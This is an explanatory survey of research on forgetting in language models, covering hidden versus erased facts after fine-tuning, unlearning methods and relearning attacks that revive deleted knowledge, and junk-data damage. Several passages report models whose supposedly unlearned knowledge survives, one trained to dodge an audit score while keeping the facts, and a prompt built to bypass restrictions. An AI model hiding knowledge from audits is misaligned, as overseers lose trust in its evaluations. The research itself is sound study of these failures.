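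The shared margin starts positive but soon falls close to zero, because the shared direction can select the correct half but not the correct answer within it. Suppose it has reached zero, with $s = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$. While the network is confidently wrong and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is −1, the bracketed part equals +2 and the shift grows, but once the network has learned the new facts and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is +1, it equals −2 and the shift shrinks. Without normalization, the equation becomes $\dot s = \alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term to reduce the shift. Consistent with this, networks without normalization collapsed and never recovered.

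The recovery is incomplete even with normalization. The force that reverses the shift depends on the errors for the new facts, so it fades as those errors disappear. The second matrix also keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. When Palit and colleagues kept that matrix fixed during fine-tuning, recovered recall rose from 56% to 61%.

### Why individual facts erode

The shared part of the keys moves all the old facts together, but the individual parts also overlap slightly with the new keys. These small overlaps move each old fact in its own direction. If $\varepsilon_a$ is the distance and direction by which fact $a$ has departed from the common shift, then

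$$\dot\varepsilon_a = -\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{n}\sum_b k_b\cdot(e_a-\bar e_A)\,\delta_b$$

where $\bar e_A$ is the average of the individual parts in A. Nothing on the right depends on $\varepsilon_a$, so a fact that has drifted far meets no force pulling it back. The changes accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors.

The network's answer for an old fact drifts towards the answers for new facts whose keys happen to resemble the old fact's key. When the network got a fact in A wrong, it gave the answer for the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer for a random new fact.

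Palit and colleagues separated the two kinds of damage by removing the part of the update to $W_1$ that acts on the shared direction. When recall of A was at its lowest, this raised it from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised recall from 55% to only 91%, because erosion had damaged the rest. They also blocked the shared part of every update from the start. This prevented the sudden collapse but not the slow erosion. After 5,000 steps, recall was 45%, compared with 51% in ordinary training.

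Palit and colleagues use the word "catastrophic" only for the erosion. They found that it lasts through further fine-tuning, but this does not establish that the facts were erased, because they did not compare relearning of the eroded facts with a never-trained control.

### Removing the shift from trained networks

Palit and colleagues tested whether the explanation holds in their Transformer as well as in a two-matrix network. For each old fact in A, they measured how the answer scores had changed since fine-tuning began. They averaged this change over all facts of the same kind, such as birthplaces, and subtracted the average from every score. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the version with feed-forward layers, the subtraction raised recall at its lowest point from 53% to 99%.

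This correction uses scores from the original model, but it applies the same adjustment to everyone's birthplace, so it could not have restored the lost facts about who was born where. That information had to come from the fine-tuned model.

Palit and colleagues then studied OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights. Its old facts came from a public collection about real companies, people and places, and it recalled 87% of the 422 test facts before fine-tuning. In separate runs, they fine-tuned it on facts about invented people with random employers and home cities, and on facts about real products and their manufacturers. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old answer.

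Palit and colleagues edited this model's weights. The update to each weight matrix is the difference between its current and original values, and can be written as a sum of simple patterns of change. They removed the largest pattern from each of 112 matrices. This pattern accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical update.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
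|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size left recall of the old facts unchanged. The real edit also removed some of what the model had just learned, so it might only have moved the model back towards its starting point. To check, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of the new product facts. When both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%, so the edit did more than undo some of the training. But it relies on the original weights, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for repair.

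When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and partly returned without the edit, but when they were about real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the subject of a fact suggests its answer. An invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, but a car model suggests a car manufacturer. The shared direction therefore keeps helping with the product facts, and there is no training pressure to reverse the shift.

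If this is right, fine-tuning on realistic material could often hide old facts rather than overwrite them, because such material contains many of these regularities. The evidence so far comes from one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

### Facts taught one at a time

A model in use may need many small updates, each applied to weights that earlier updates have changed. O'Neill and colleagues taught 20 invented facts, one after another, to Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. One fact, for example, was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. In some runs they repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats. In others they used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

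After the last update, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts. The model trained on varied examples answered 46%. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

Varied examples might have protected the old facts either by storing them more robustly or by making later updates less harmful. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, using either repeated statements or varied examples at each stage. The model answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44–48% when they came as varied examples. The method used for the first fact made no clear difference, so the protection came from the later training.

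O'Neill and colleagues also looked for traces of facts the model could no longer use, by measuring the probability it gave to a plain statement of each fact. In 54 cases from the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact, yet a median of 69% of the rise in log-probability from learning it remained. Of the model's 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact it had learned later. The newer facts seem to have displaced older ones in the model's answers without fully removing them from its weights.

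O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of one sentence is indirect evidence. Training on many invented statements could make any statement of the same kind more probable, and later updates would preserve this general effect. Comparison with a model that had learned only the other 19 facts would show how much of the 69% is due to the lost fact. O'Neill and colleagues also did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers.

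They also did not control the size of the updates. Repeating one sentence changed the weights more than training for the same number of steps on varied examples, which may explain part of the advantage. Even the varied training lowered the model's average score on a small set of unrelated questions, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, from 81% to 62.3% after 20 updates.

### Whether new facts corrupt old ones

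Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, concluded that fine-tuning destroys stored facts. They trained small Transformers on biographies of invented people and then fine-tuned them on biographies of new ones. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Adding some of the original biographies to the fine-tuning data helped restore the lost facts but did not prevent the initial collapse.

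Zucchet and colleagues considered two explanations for the sudden loss. One was that learning about new people might disrupt the attention patterns the model uses to look up a fact, leaving the fact itself intact, but these patterns barely changed. The other was that new facts corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers, where much of a model's factual knowledge is thought to be stored. They favoured the second explanation because a small feed-forward network with no attention showed the same sudden loss.

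Later work by Palit and colleagues, including Zucchet, makes that evidence look less decisive. In their Transformer with feed-forward layers, the weights that direct attention carried only 3% of the common shift. Almost all the rest was in the feed-forward weights and the attention weights that write information into the hidden state. Attention patterns should therefore stay stable even if the facts are only hidden. A collapse in a feed-forward network does not prove corruption either, since the associative memory is also a feed-forward network and its old facts survived the collapse.

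However, the common shift may not explain every sudden loss. Palit and colleagues had to split the answers into halves themselves, because ordinary invented biographies don't have this structure. Zheng and colleagues saw sudden collapses without reporting such a split, and so did Zucchet and colleagues. Almost all the old facts were still there in Zheng's experiment, but Zucchet and colleagues did not run a similar recovery test.

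### Forgetting during post-training, and the effect of scale

Invented facts are easy to track, but developers usually fine-tune a model to change how it answers. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 billion to 80 billion weights. They trained the models on legal or medical material mixed with general data and measured the changes on 28 benchmarks. They counted any harmful change in behaviour as forgetting, not only the loss of facts.

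Instruction tuning did the most damage. After legal training, Llama models lost 4.3% of their original score on tests of knowledge and skills, and Gemma models lost 11.3%, mainly in mathematics and code. Performance in other languages fell by as much as 29.4%. Gemma models also became much more likely to refuse requests that left out some detail, and their compliance score on these requests fell by 54.9%.

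Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reduced scores by an average of 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for instruction tuning under matched training conditions. It also reversed some earlier losses. Llama models' ability to follow instructions was down 13.5% after instruction tuning, but only 1.7% after subsequent preference training. Without a never-trained control, it is unclear whether the ability had survived instruction tuning or preference training taught it again.

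The effect of model size on forgetting is unclear. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' reasoning about nearby weight settings suggests that large networks should forget less, but Thede and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, and small and medium models lost the most in mathematics. Losses in other languages showed no consistent relation to size. The 80-billion-weight Qwen model, for instance, lost 16.4% on multilingual tests after legal training, although its score on a hard general knowledge test rose by 0.4%.

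Seven models are too few to isolate the effect of size, especially when they come from three families and the largest has a different architecture from the rest. Thede and colleagues also used the same training settings for every model, which may not suit small and large models equally well. The results also depend on the choice of test, since the largest Qwen model would appear to have forgotten nothing if only general knowledge had been measured.

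The amount of new material has had a more consistent effect. Zucchet and colleagues found that adding more new people made the early collapse worse. In OLMo 2 1B, Palit and colleagues saw a deeper and longer collapse with 1,000 invented people than with 250. This fits their equations, in which each new fact affects its own hidden state with weight $1/n$. Each fact therefore takes longer to learn when there are more of them, which delays the reversal of the common shift.

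### Poor representations as a cause

Most researchers treat forgetting as a consequence of gradient descent on shared weights. Lehman and Stanley (2026) argue in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* that much of it may occur because ordinary training organizes those weights poorly. In a well-organized network, each regularity in the data has a single mechanism, and independent features stay separate. A poorly organized network may handle the same regularity in several places and tangle unrelated features together. The two networks can give the same outputs but respond differently to further training.

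The simplest example is the function $y = |x|$, whose graph is a symmetrical V. A network designed by hand can use one weight to control the slope of both arms. Training it only on positive values of $x$ can then make both arms steeper, and retraining it on the original function, again only for positive $x$, restores both. In a network trained from scratch, the arms usually aren't linked this way, so repeated changes to the right arm can distort the left.

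Lehman and Stanley tested this by fine-tuning networks back and forth between two patterns on part of the input range and measuring the damage to the rest. They used networks that compute simple functions like this one, and small networks that draw pictures. The well-organized picture networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. In one that draws a skull, changing a single weight smoothly opens the mouth. The well-organized networks forgot substantially less than conventionally trained networks that produced the same outputs. Training new networks to copy the better internal organization also reduced forgetting, which is evidence that the organization itself was the cause.

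In older work on image classifiers, Ramasesh and colleagues found that forgetting was worst when two tasks were moderately similar. Very different tasks interfered little because they used different features, and nearly identical tasks required the same answers. When the researchers added an "other" category of miscellaneous images to the first task, the network learned to represent unfamiliar images differently from the original classes, and it forgot less during the second task.

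Lehman and Stanley's argument refines French's view that shared weights cause forgetting. In the symmetrical network, sharing a weight between the two arms protects the old pattern. But a new pattern that breaks the symmetry, or even a compatible one with a very different slope, can destroy the organization. The experiments also used very small networks and highly regular patterns. Many facts in a language model are arbitrary, like the birthday of an invented person, and don't follow from any regularity that a better representation could capture.

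## What deliberate unlearning shows about erasing knowledge

Ordinary fine-tuning damages old knowledge only as a side effect, but unlearning researchers try to destroy it deliberately, usually because it is private, copyrighted or dangerous. They choose the loss, the data and the number of training steps for that purpose, so their failures show how hard it is to erase a fact from a trained network.

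### Methods of unlearning

Gradient ascent runs training backwards, so that each step raises the loss on the unwanted material. This loss has no upper limit, and the steps can go on until the model is useless. Most versions therefore add a retain term, which is the ordinary loss on material the model should keep:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ protects the rest of the model but weakens the unlearning. Ascent can also ruin an answer without removing the information behind it. Suppose the two-weight model has almost learned task A, with its first weight 0.1 below the right answer. Each step of ascent at a learning rate of 0.5 multiplies this error by 1.5, so after ten steps the weight is 5.77 below the right answer. The weight is then −4.77 if the right answer was 1 and −3.77 if the right answer was 2, so anyone who knows the procedure can still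 work out which it was.

Training on wrong answers keeps the usual direction of training but changes the targets. One of Deeb and Roger's questions is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as the options. Their method trains the model on a false sentence for each of the three wrong years. Omitting only 1975 points to the right answer, and the weights may still depend on that answer. Xu and colleagues test a similar method that replaces the true labels with random ones, so that the model spreads its predictions evenly.

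A third method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the network so that its activations in a few chosen layers move towards random values when a prompt concerns the unwanted material, and stay close to their original values otherwise. Later layers then receive noise instead of information they could use to answer, but the weights that store that knowledge may have hardly changed.

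### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger applied all three methods to Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Some of the facts came from its pretraining, such as the dates of twentieth-century events. Others were birth years of made-up people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. They made the model unlearn the facts as plain sentences, then retrained it on 628 of them as multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. Because the format changed, a method could not pass by blocking only one wording.

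The researchers set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Gradient ascent and RMU substantially reduced accuracy on the pretraining facts, while training on wrong answers reduced it less. Retraining then restored most of the lost accuracy, with a recovery rate of at least 88% for every method on every set of pretraining facts.

Guessing cannot explain a recovery rate this high. If the original model scored 80% on four-choice questions, a model that only guessed would recover about 31%. A general sense of history might raise that figure somewhat, and there is no control model that was never trained on these facts, but most of the dates must have stayed in the weights.

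For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was again high after RMU, but it stayed below 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays could reach roughly the same rate, so these two methods may have erased most of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than those of pretraining. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and the result was sensitive to details of the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays by mistake, and retraining did recover the information. Many unlearning experiments use invented facts, which may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

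A low recovery rate could also mean that the retraining was too weak to uncover facts hidden one person at a time. Deeb and Roger built a model with facts hidden this way. They taught it birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them while changing only the second half. The retain term covered other people's birthdays, so the unlearning had to hide some people's birthdays and not others'. The model's accuracy was then 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the rest. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%.

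### Stronger unlearning

The dates might have survived because the retain term limits the unlearning, so Deeb and Roger weakened that term in RMU. This damaged the rest of the model before it removed the dates. When accuracy on other material had dropped to 25%, the level expected from guessing on four-choice questions, retraining still restored high accuracy on the historical dates. Retraining often worked even with no retain term.

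A good score straight after unlearning also does not reliably predict how well the unlearning will last. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning most strongly reversed the effects of the methods that had scored best beforehand, on three different models. The largest reversals were on Zephyr-7B, where RMU and one other method had brought accuracy on the targeted questions close to chance, and relearning raised it by 28 and 27 percentage points.

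### One request and a hundred

A developer who accepts deletion requests must apply each new one to weights that earlier requests have already changed. Xu and colleagues compared single and repeated requests. They used Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, for scientific abstracts and code, and Qwen-2.5-7B for mathematics.

After a single unlearning request, gradient ascent without a retain term lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the targeted text from 78.9% to between 65.4% and 58.2%, depending on the learning rate. Across the six methods Xu and colleagues compared, one pass of relearning on that text generally restored most of the lost accuracy. They call this loss reversible and non-catastrophic, but "non-catastrophic" understates the damage from plain gradient ascent, which also cut accuracy from 65.5% to between 54.0% and 49.5% on text the model should have kept.

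Repeated requests did far more harm. The table gives Yi-6B's accuracy after gradient ascent, and again after relearning on all the targeted text:

| Learning rate | Requests | Targeted text, after unlearning | Kept text, after unlearning | Targeted text, after relearning | Kept text, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 16.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
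| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 36.3% | 36.1% | 70.5% | 58.7% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The first two rows show catastrophic but reversible losses, and the last shows a catastrophic, irreversible loss. The third falls somewhere between reversible and irreversible, since relearning left gaps of 8.4 and 6.8 points.

Xu and colleagues also report a reversible, non-catastrophic result for repeated unlearning requests. They used negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler variant of gradient ascent that penalizes the model for assigning high probability to the unwanted text. Accuracy on the targeted text was 71.6% after six requests at the higher learning rate and 71.2% after relearning, so the loss was mild, but relearning did not reverse it.

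The irreversible loss in the last row is a poor example of erasure. The model's score on a standard test of school mathematics fell from 39.6% to zero, and relearning did not raise it. Its perplexity on the targeted text was still about 137,000 after training on that text. A working model would have learned something from the same data, so the unlearning had damaged the model's ability to learn as well as its knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports a similar outcome for three collapsed versions of Llama-3.1-8B, which regained at most 1.2 points. However, relearning partly repaired the collapse in a more fragile model.

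The point at which a model can no longer recover also depends on the model and the task. Yi-6B remained fully recoverable after a hundred unlearning requests at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The same setting reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's score in school mathematics from 80.1% to zero, and relearning did not raise it. After only six requests at that rate, the score also fell to zero, but relearning restored it to 77.8%.

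### Which text restores the most

In the run where Yi-6B's accuracy on the targeted text had fallen to zero, training on that text again restored accuracy fastest. A tenth of it raised accuracy to 67.3%, slightly more than the full amount of unrelated text did. Retained text from the same field was slow at first. A tenth of it raised accuracy to only 0.05%, but 60% of it raised accuracy to 45.2% and the full amount to 75.9%.

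Recovery was fastest with the lost text itself, but this is the weakest evidence that anything survived, because the model learns its content again from that text. The model cannot relearn that content from unrelated text, but the recovery that unrelated text produced still doesn't measure memory of particular documents. Repeated unlearning at a similar learning rate had also ruined accuracy on kept text, so part of the gain probably came from a restored ability to handle text of any kind.

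Xu and colleagues tried to recover the text without retraining by rewording the inputs, adding a prompt designed to bypass restrictions, supplying five examples of the lost text, and rounding the weights to four bits. None of these methods raised accuracy above 0.03%, but a short relearning run raised it to 78.2%, so failing these tests doesn't show that the text is unrecoverable.

Xu and colleagues found one case in which only the targeted text appeared to be irreversibly lost. They combined gradient ascent and a retain term with WAGLE, which changes only the weights that most influence the targeted text. After 50 unlearning requests, Yi-6B's accuracy was 37.8% on the targeted text and 55.9% on kept text. Relearning on kept text, using half as much text as the requests had covered, raised these figures to only 46.9% and 58.3%. In a harsher run, relearning on unrelated text raised accuracy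 on the targeted text from 27.8% to 31.5%. Two other models behaved similarly.

They call this "seemingly irreversible" because they did not retrain the model on the targeted text in this experiment. In their main experiments, a tenth of that text had been enough for recovery, so the loss may last only until someone retrains the model on something close to what it lost. The loss also extended to text the model was meant to keep, where accuracy had fallen by 10 to 14 points before relearning.

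### Why unrelated training revives knowledge

Training on other material can restore an unlearned fact because unlearning usually disturbs that other material too. In the two-weight model, the weights (1, −0.75) solve both tasks. Lowering the first weight to 0.5 to unlearn A reduces the answer to A from 1 to 0.5, but it also shifts the answer to B from 0 to −0.3 because B uses the same weight. One step of retraining on B corrects B's error and moves the weights to (0.68, −0.51), which raises the answer to A to 0.68 without any training on A. If the unlearning had kept B's answer at exactly 0, there would have been no error to correct and A would not have recovered.

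Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tested this in networks so small that they could read the stored knowledge from the weights. Each two-layer network learned to tell whether a list of true and false values satisfied a logical formula, such as "(a and b and c and d) or (e and f and g and h)". Each bracketed clause counted as one piece of knowledge and left a visible pattern in the first layer's weights.

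In one experiment, researchers removed a clause from a network by gradient ascent or with a task vector. For the task vector, they fine-tuned a copy of the network to strengthen the clause, then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. Both methods stopped the network from recognising the clause but left the clause's pattern almost intact. When they then trained the network only on the other clauses, the lost clause returned within 60 passes in 46% of runs after gradient ascent and 83% after the task vector.

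To test whether the weights had drifted back by chance or the training had pushed them back, Kodama and colleagues measured the fraction of each clause's movement that lay along the line between its erased and original weights. For a clause with four variables, random movement would give an average fraction of about 0.42. In networks erased with the task vector, the average during unrelated training was between 0.96 and 1, which makes random drift an unlikely explanation. However, this measure doesn't distinguish movement towards the original weights from movement away from them, and clauses that had never been erased gave nearly the same values.

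In language models, the wording of the new training data matters as well. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, used TOFU, a standard set of questions about 200 invented authors. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn ten of the authors, then trained some copies of the model on other questions about those ten and other copies on questions asking for the names of different authors. They then tested whether the model could name the ten from details such as place and date of birth.

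After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the questions about different authors restored lost names, while other questions about the people whose names were lost restored none. This is surprising because those other questions could contain the missing name, as in "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?" An answer counted only if it gave the exact full name, which nobody could guess from questions about other people, so the restored names must have survived in the weights.

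Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating the fixed wording of an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", from the name itself. Gradient ascent raised the loss on the fixed wording more than the loss on the name. New questions in the same format quickly restored the wording, and the name with it. When they first rephrased the targeted questions in many ways, unlearning suppressed both parts about equally. After 50 steps of this unlearning, questions about other authors' names no longer revived anything. The rephrasing also did less damage to other knowledge, but it may only have blocked one way of recovering the names.

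An earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that training on text about a related topic revives the most erased knowledge. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so models trained for one pass received different numbers of updates. Most of the related text's advantage disappeared when the models received equal numbers of updates and each was scored at its best point. In a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text revived about as much knowledge as text about the books.

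### Whether recovery can be forecast

A developer would like to know how much a model might recover without having to attack it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested a score called J-Access on 398 publicly available models that had unlearned TOFU authors by one of eight methods. For each question that a model fails to answer with the author's name, the score estimates what its intermediate activations would contribute to the output. The name counts as accessible if any part of it ranks among the ten most favoured tokens. The score is then

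$$J(\theta) = \frac{A(\theta) - A(\theta_g)}{A(\theta_0) - A(\theta_g)}$$

Here $A$ is the share of these questions for which the name is accessible, $\theta$ is the weights of the audited model, $\theta_0$ those of the original model, and $\theta_g$ those of the never-trained control. The score is 1 if the names are as accessible as in the original and 0 if they are no more accessible than in the control. The median was 0.69, so a typical model had closed less than a third of the gap between the original and the control.

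Song and colleagues then retrained the control and a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. Models with higher scores needed fewer steps to recover, with a rank correlation of −0.70. Scores were more weakly correlated, at 0.35, with how many more answers a model recovered than the control. That correlation fell to 0.18 among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, where a forecast would be most useful.

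The score could not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that came back and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about half the time, no better than chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, so retraining on a few of them reopens it for the rest. This resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues found in ordinary forgetting.

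Training a model to lower its J-Access score reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of lost answers that returned after retraining rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The model had apparently learned to keep the names out of the places that the score measures.

Some models did resist recovery. Certain versions of gradient ascent with a retain term counted as deep deletions on a separate test, which transfers activations between models to trace where a fact still has an effect. These versions recovered only 2.5% of their lost answers, compared with 80% for shallow versions of the same method. They also did better than the shallow versions on other material, so general collapse doesn't explain the low recovery. Deep versions of RMU recovered nothing, but Song and colleagues give no score for those models' other abilities. The models learned these facts in fine-tuning, as with the invented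 birthdays, so the results may not hold for facts learned in pretraining.

Xu and colleagues propose another warning sign, the average distance that a network's internal activations move during unlearning. Yi-6B recovered fully after distances of about 10 to 12 but did not recover after a distance of 133. But the scale differs between models. Qwen3-14B recovered to 77.0% from a distance of 40, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 34, stayed at 0.2%. The measure is meant to replace relearning tests, but a developer would have to run those tests on each model to calibrate it.

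### Copying a model into a fresh network

The usual standard for unlearning is a model retrained without the unwanted material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that falls short of this standard but slows the relearning of TOFU authors more than gradient ascent, NPO or training the model to say it doesn't know.

Distillation comes closer by leaving the old weights behind. A new network, the student, starts from random weights and learns to copy the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Let $Y$ be the fact, $O$ the teacher's outputs during copying, and $\theta_s$ the student's final weights. If the student's starting point and the prompts don't depend on the fact, everything the student learns about it must come through those outputs. It follows that

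$$I(\theta_s, Y) \le I(O, Y)$$

Lee, Foote and colleagues propose unlearning the material first and then distilling the result into a fresh network, the student. The student's weights can't contain more information about a fact than the outputs it learns from, and suppressing a fact in the outputs is what ordinary unlearning does best. In their experiment with Korean, only the network that kept its old weights relearned the language unusually fast, which supports this approach.

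The guarantee depends on how completely the teacher suppresses the knowledge. If the teacher outputs a refusal when asked for a birthday but still assigns the correct year a slightly higher probability than the others, a student that copies its probabilities could learn the year. The student may also fail to learn useful abilities that the copying prompts don't exercise.

Kodama and colleagues distilled their small networks too, using only examples of the clauses they wanted to keep. The student's weights did not resemble the original pattern for the missing clause, and training on other clauses never restored it. Training on only the missing clause restored it after a median of 17 passes, compared with 7 for networks that had unlearned it through gradient ascent.

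Training on all the clauses together also failed to restore the missing one within 60 passes. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the student had organized its weights around the other clauses and couldn't easily fit in another. If a newly initialised network could learn the full set in the same time, that would show that the student had lost some ability to learn and didn't just lack the knowledge. They did not report that comparison.

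### Never training on the material

Filtering the material out before pretraining avoids the need to remove it later. A fact that appears nowhere in the training data, and that nobody could infer from the rest, cannot affect the weights. The models in *Deep Ignorance* come close to this for the documents its filters caught. They could still have learned the material from anything the filters missed, and a broad filter also removes harmless knowledge.

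Filtering also requires the developer to know in advance what to exclude. A request to delete someone's date of birth may arrive after pretraining has finished, and honouring it by filtering means training again without the relevant documents. Sharded training reduces the amount of retraining by dividing the data among separate models, so that only the model trained on those documents has to be retrained. A model with no trace of the date can still learn it later from a single new document.

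## Damage from junk, false and poisoned training data

Bad training data can remove knowledge or capabilities from a model, as unlearning is meant to, but it can also add careless habits, false answers or a hidden response to a trigger. The developer then wants to remove these and keep everything else. The difficulty varies enormously between experiments. About 120 good examples almost completely reversed one kind of damage, but much of another kind remained after 50,000.

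### The "Brain Rot" experiment

"Brain rot" is a popular term for the mental dullness that people blame on trivial online content. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether junk text has a similar, lasting effect on language models. They now describe the work as a pilot study on Twitter/X, where all their junk text came from.

They began with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. "Engagement junk" was posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. "Quality junk" was posts that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, identified as conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait or boasts about personal success, and the control posts were those it rated as high-quality. Its labels agreed with human annotators' labels 76%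 of the time.

Xing and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models three passes of continual pretraining on junk or control posts. Each dataset contained 1.22 million tokens, the total available in long posts with no engagement. Afterward, they fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, because training on either kind of post had weakened the models' ability to follow instructions.

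Under both definitions, the models trained on junk did worse than the control models at reasoning and at using long texts. The average difference was more than 0.3 on Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two groups by the spread within them and corrects for small samples. The correction matters because each group had only four models.

The clearest evidence that junk caused the decline is that scores fell as the share of engagement junk rose. Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on posts with different shares of junk and tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, with a prompt to reason step by step. The base model, which had the Alpaca tuning but no posts, scored 77.2%. The model scored 72.1% with control posts alone, then 71.2%, 69.3% and 64.1% as engagement junk rose to 20%, 50% and 80% of the mixture, and 57.2% with only engagement junk. Quality junk did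 less harm, as scores stayed within a point of the base model's until all the posts were junk, when they dropped to 67.7%.

The shortness of the posts explains only part of this. When Xing and colleagues sorted posts by length alone, the gap between control and junk on these questions was 10.0 points, compared with 16.6 points when they sorted by popularity alone. The text doesn't show how popular a post was, but the popular short posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts, which may partly explain the effect of popularity.

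The model trained on engagement junk skipped reasoning entirely in 75% of its 501 wrong answers, compared with 30% of the 402 wrong answers from a model trained on posts chosen only for being short.

### How much of the decline is due to junk

Some of this decline could be ordinary forgetting. To check, Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on the same amount of C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and on randomly chosen posts. They then trained all the models in this table on the 5,000 Alpaca examples. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. AdvBench measures how readily a model complies with harmful requests, so a higher AdvBench score is worse.

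| Continual pretraining on | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Control posts (long, no engagement) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Engagement junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

On RULER, junk did a great deal of harm and ordinary web text (C4) did little. On the science questions, however, junk lowered scores by 20 points and C4 alone lowered them by 10.6. Junk therefore lowered these scores by 14.9 points more than control posts did, but by only 9.4 points more than C4 did.

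Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models. It scored 14.9 points lower on the science questions after training on engagement junk than after training on control posts, while the difference was 4.5 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.9 for Qwen3 4B. A Llama model with 70 billion weights lost about 5 points on ARC-Challenge without step-by-step reasoning, but Xing and colleagues compared it only with its base model, so some of that loss may come from further training itself rather than from the junk.

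### Attempts to repair the model

Xing and colleagues tried to repair Llama 3 8B after it had trained only on engagement junk. They began with reflection, in which the model revises a draft answer using a list of its faults, such as skipped steps or factual errors. This leaves the weights unchanged. When the damaged model wrote the list itself, it skipped less of its reasoning but made even more mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the list, after six rounds the damaged model skipped steps about as rarely as the base model, and many of its answers improved.

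This shows that the model could still write out its reasoning when prompted. It is weaker evidence that the model could still reason well, because the outside critic also pointed out errors of fact and logic. A fair test would give the base model the same help.

The other repairs changed the weights. Xing and colleagues increased the Alpaca tuning set from 5,000 examples to 50,000, giving it 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. In other runs, they continued pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 or up to 1.2 million tokens of control posts, then repeated the instruction tuning. The larger instruction set helped more than either kind of pretraining, but even the best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the baseline on the science questions, 9 points below it on RULER and 17.4 points worse on AdvBench. If the baseline is the top row of the table, repair recovered about 3 of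 the 20 points lost on the science questions, 14 of 23 on RULER and 10 of 27 on AdvBench.

Xing and colleagues conclude from these gaps that the damage is deeply internalised. They suggest that it reflects a persistent drift in the model's representations rather than a problem with the format of its answers.

### Whether the damage is lasting

The gaps compare a repaired model with one that did not need repair, so they show lasting harm from junk only if the repair itself did no harm. The results for C4 suggest that it did. A model trained on C4 but never on the junk scored 10.6 points below the base model on the science questions and did 13.8 points worse on AdvBench. Training on C4 is therefore unlikely to fully restore a model damaged by junk. The 17.4-point gap on AdvBench after repair is only 3.6 points wider than the gap C4 caused on its own.

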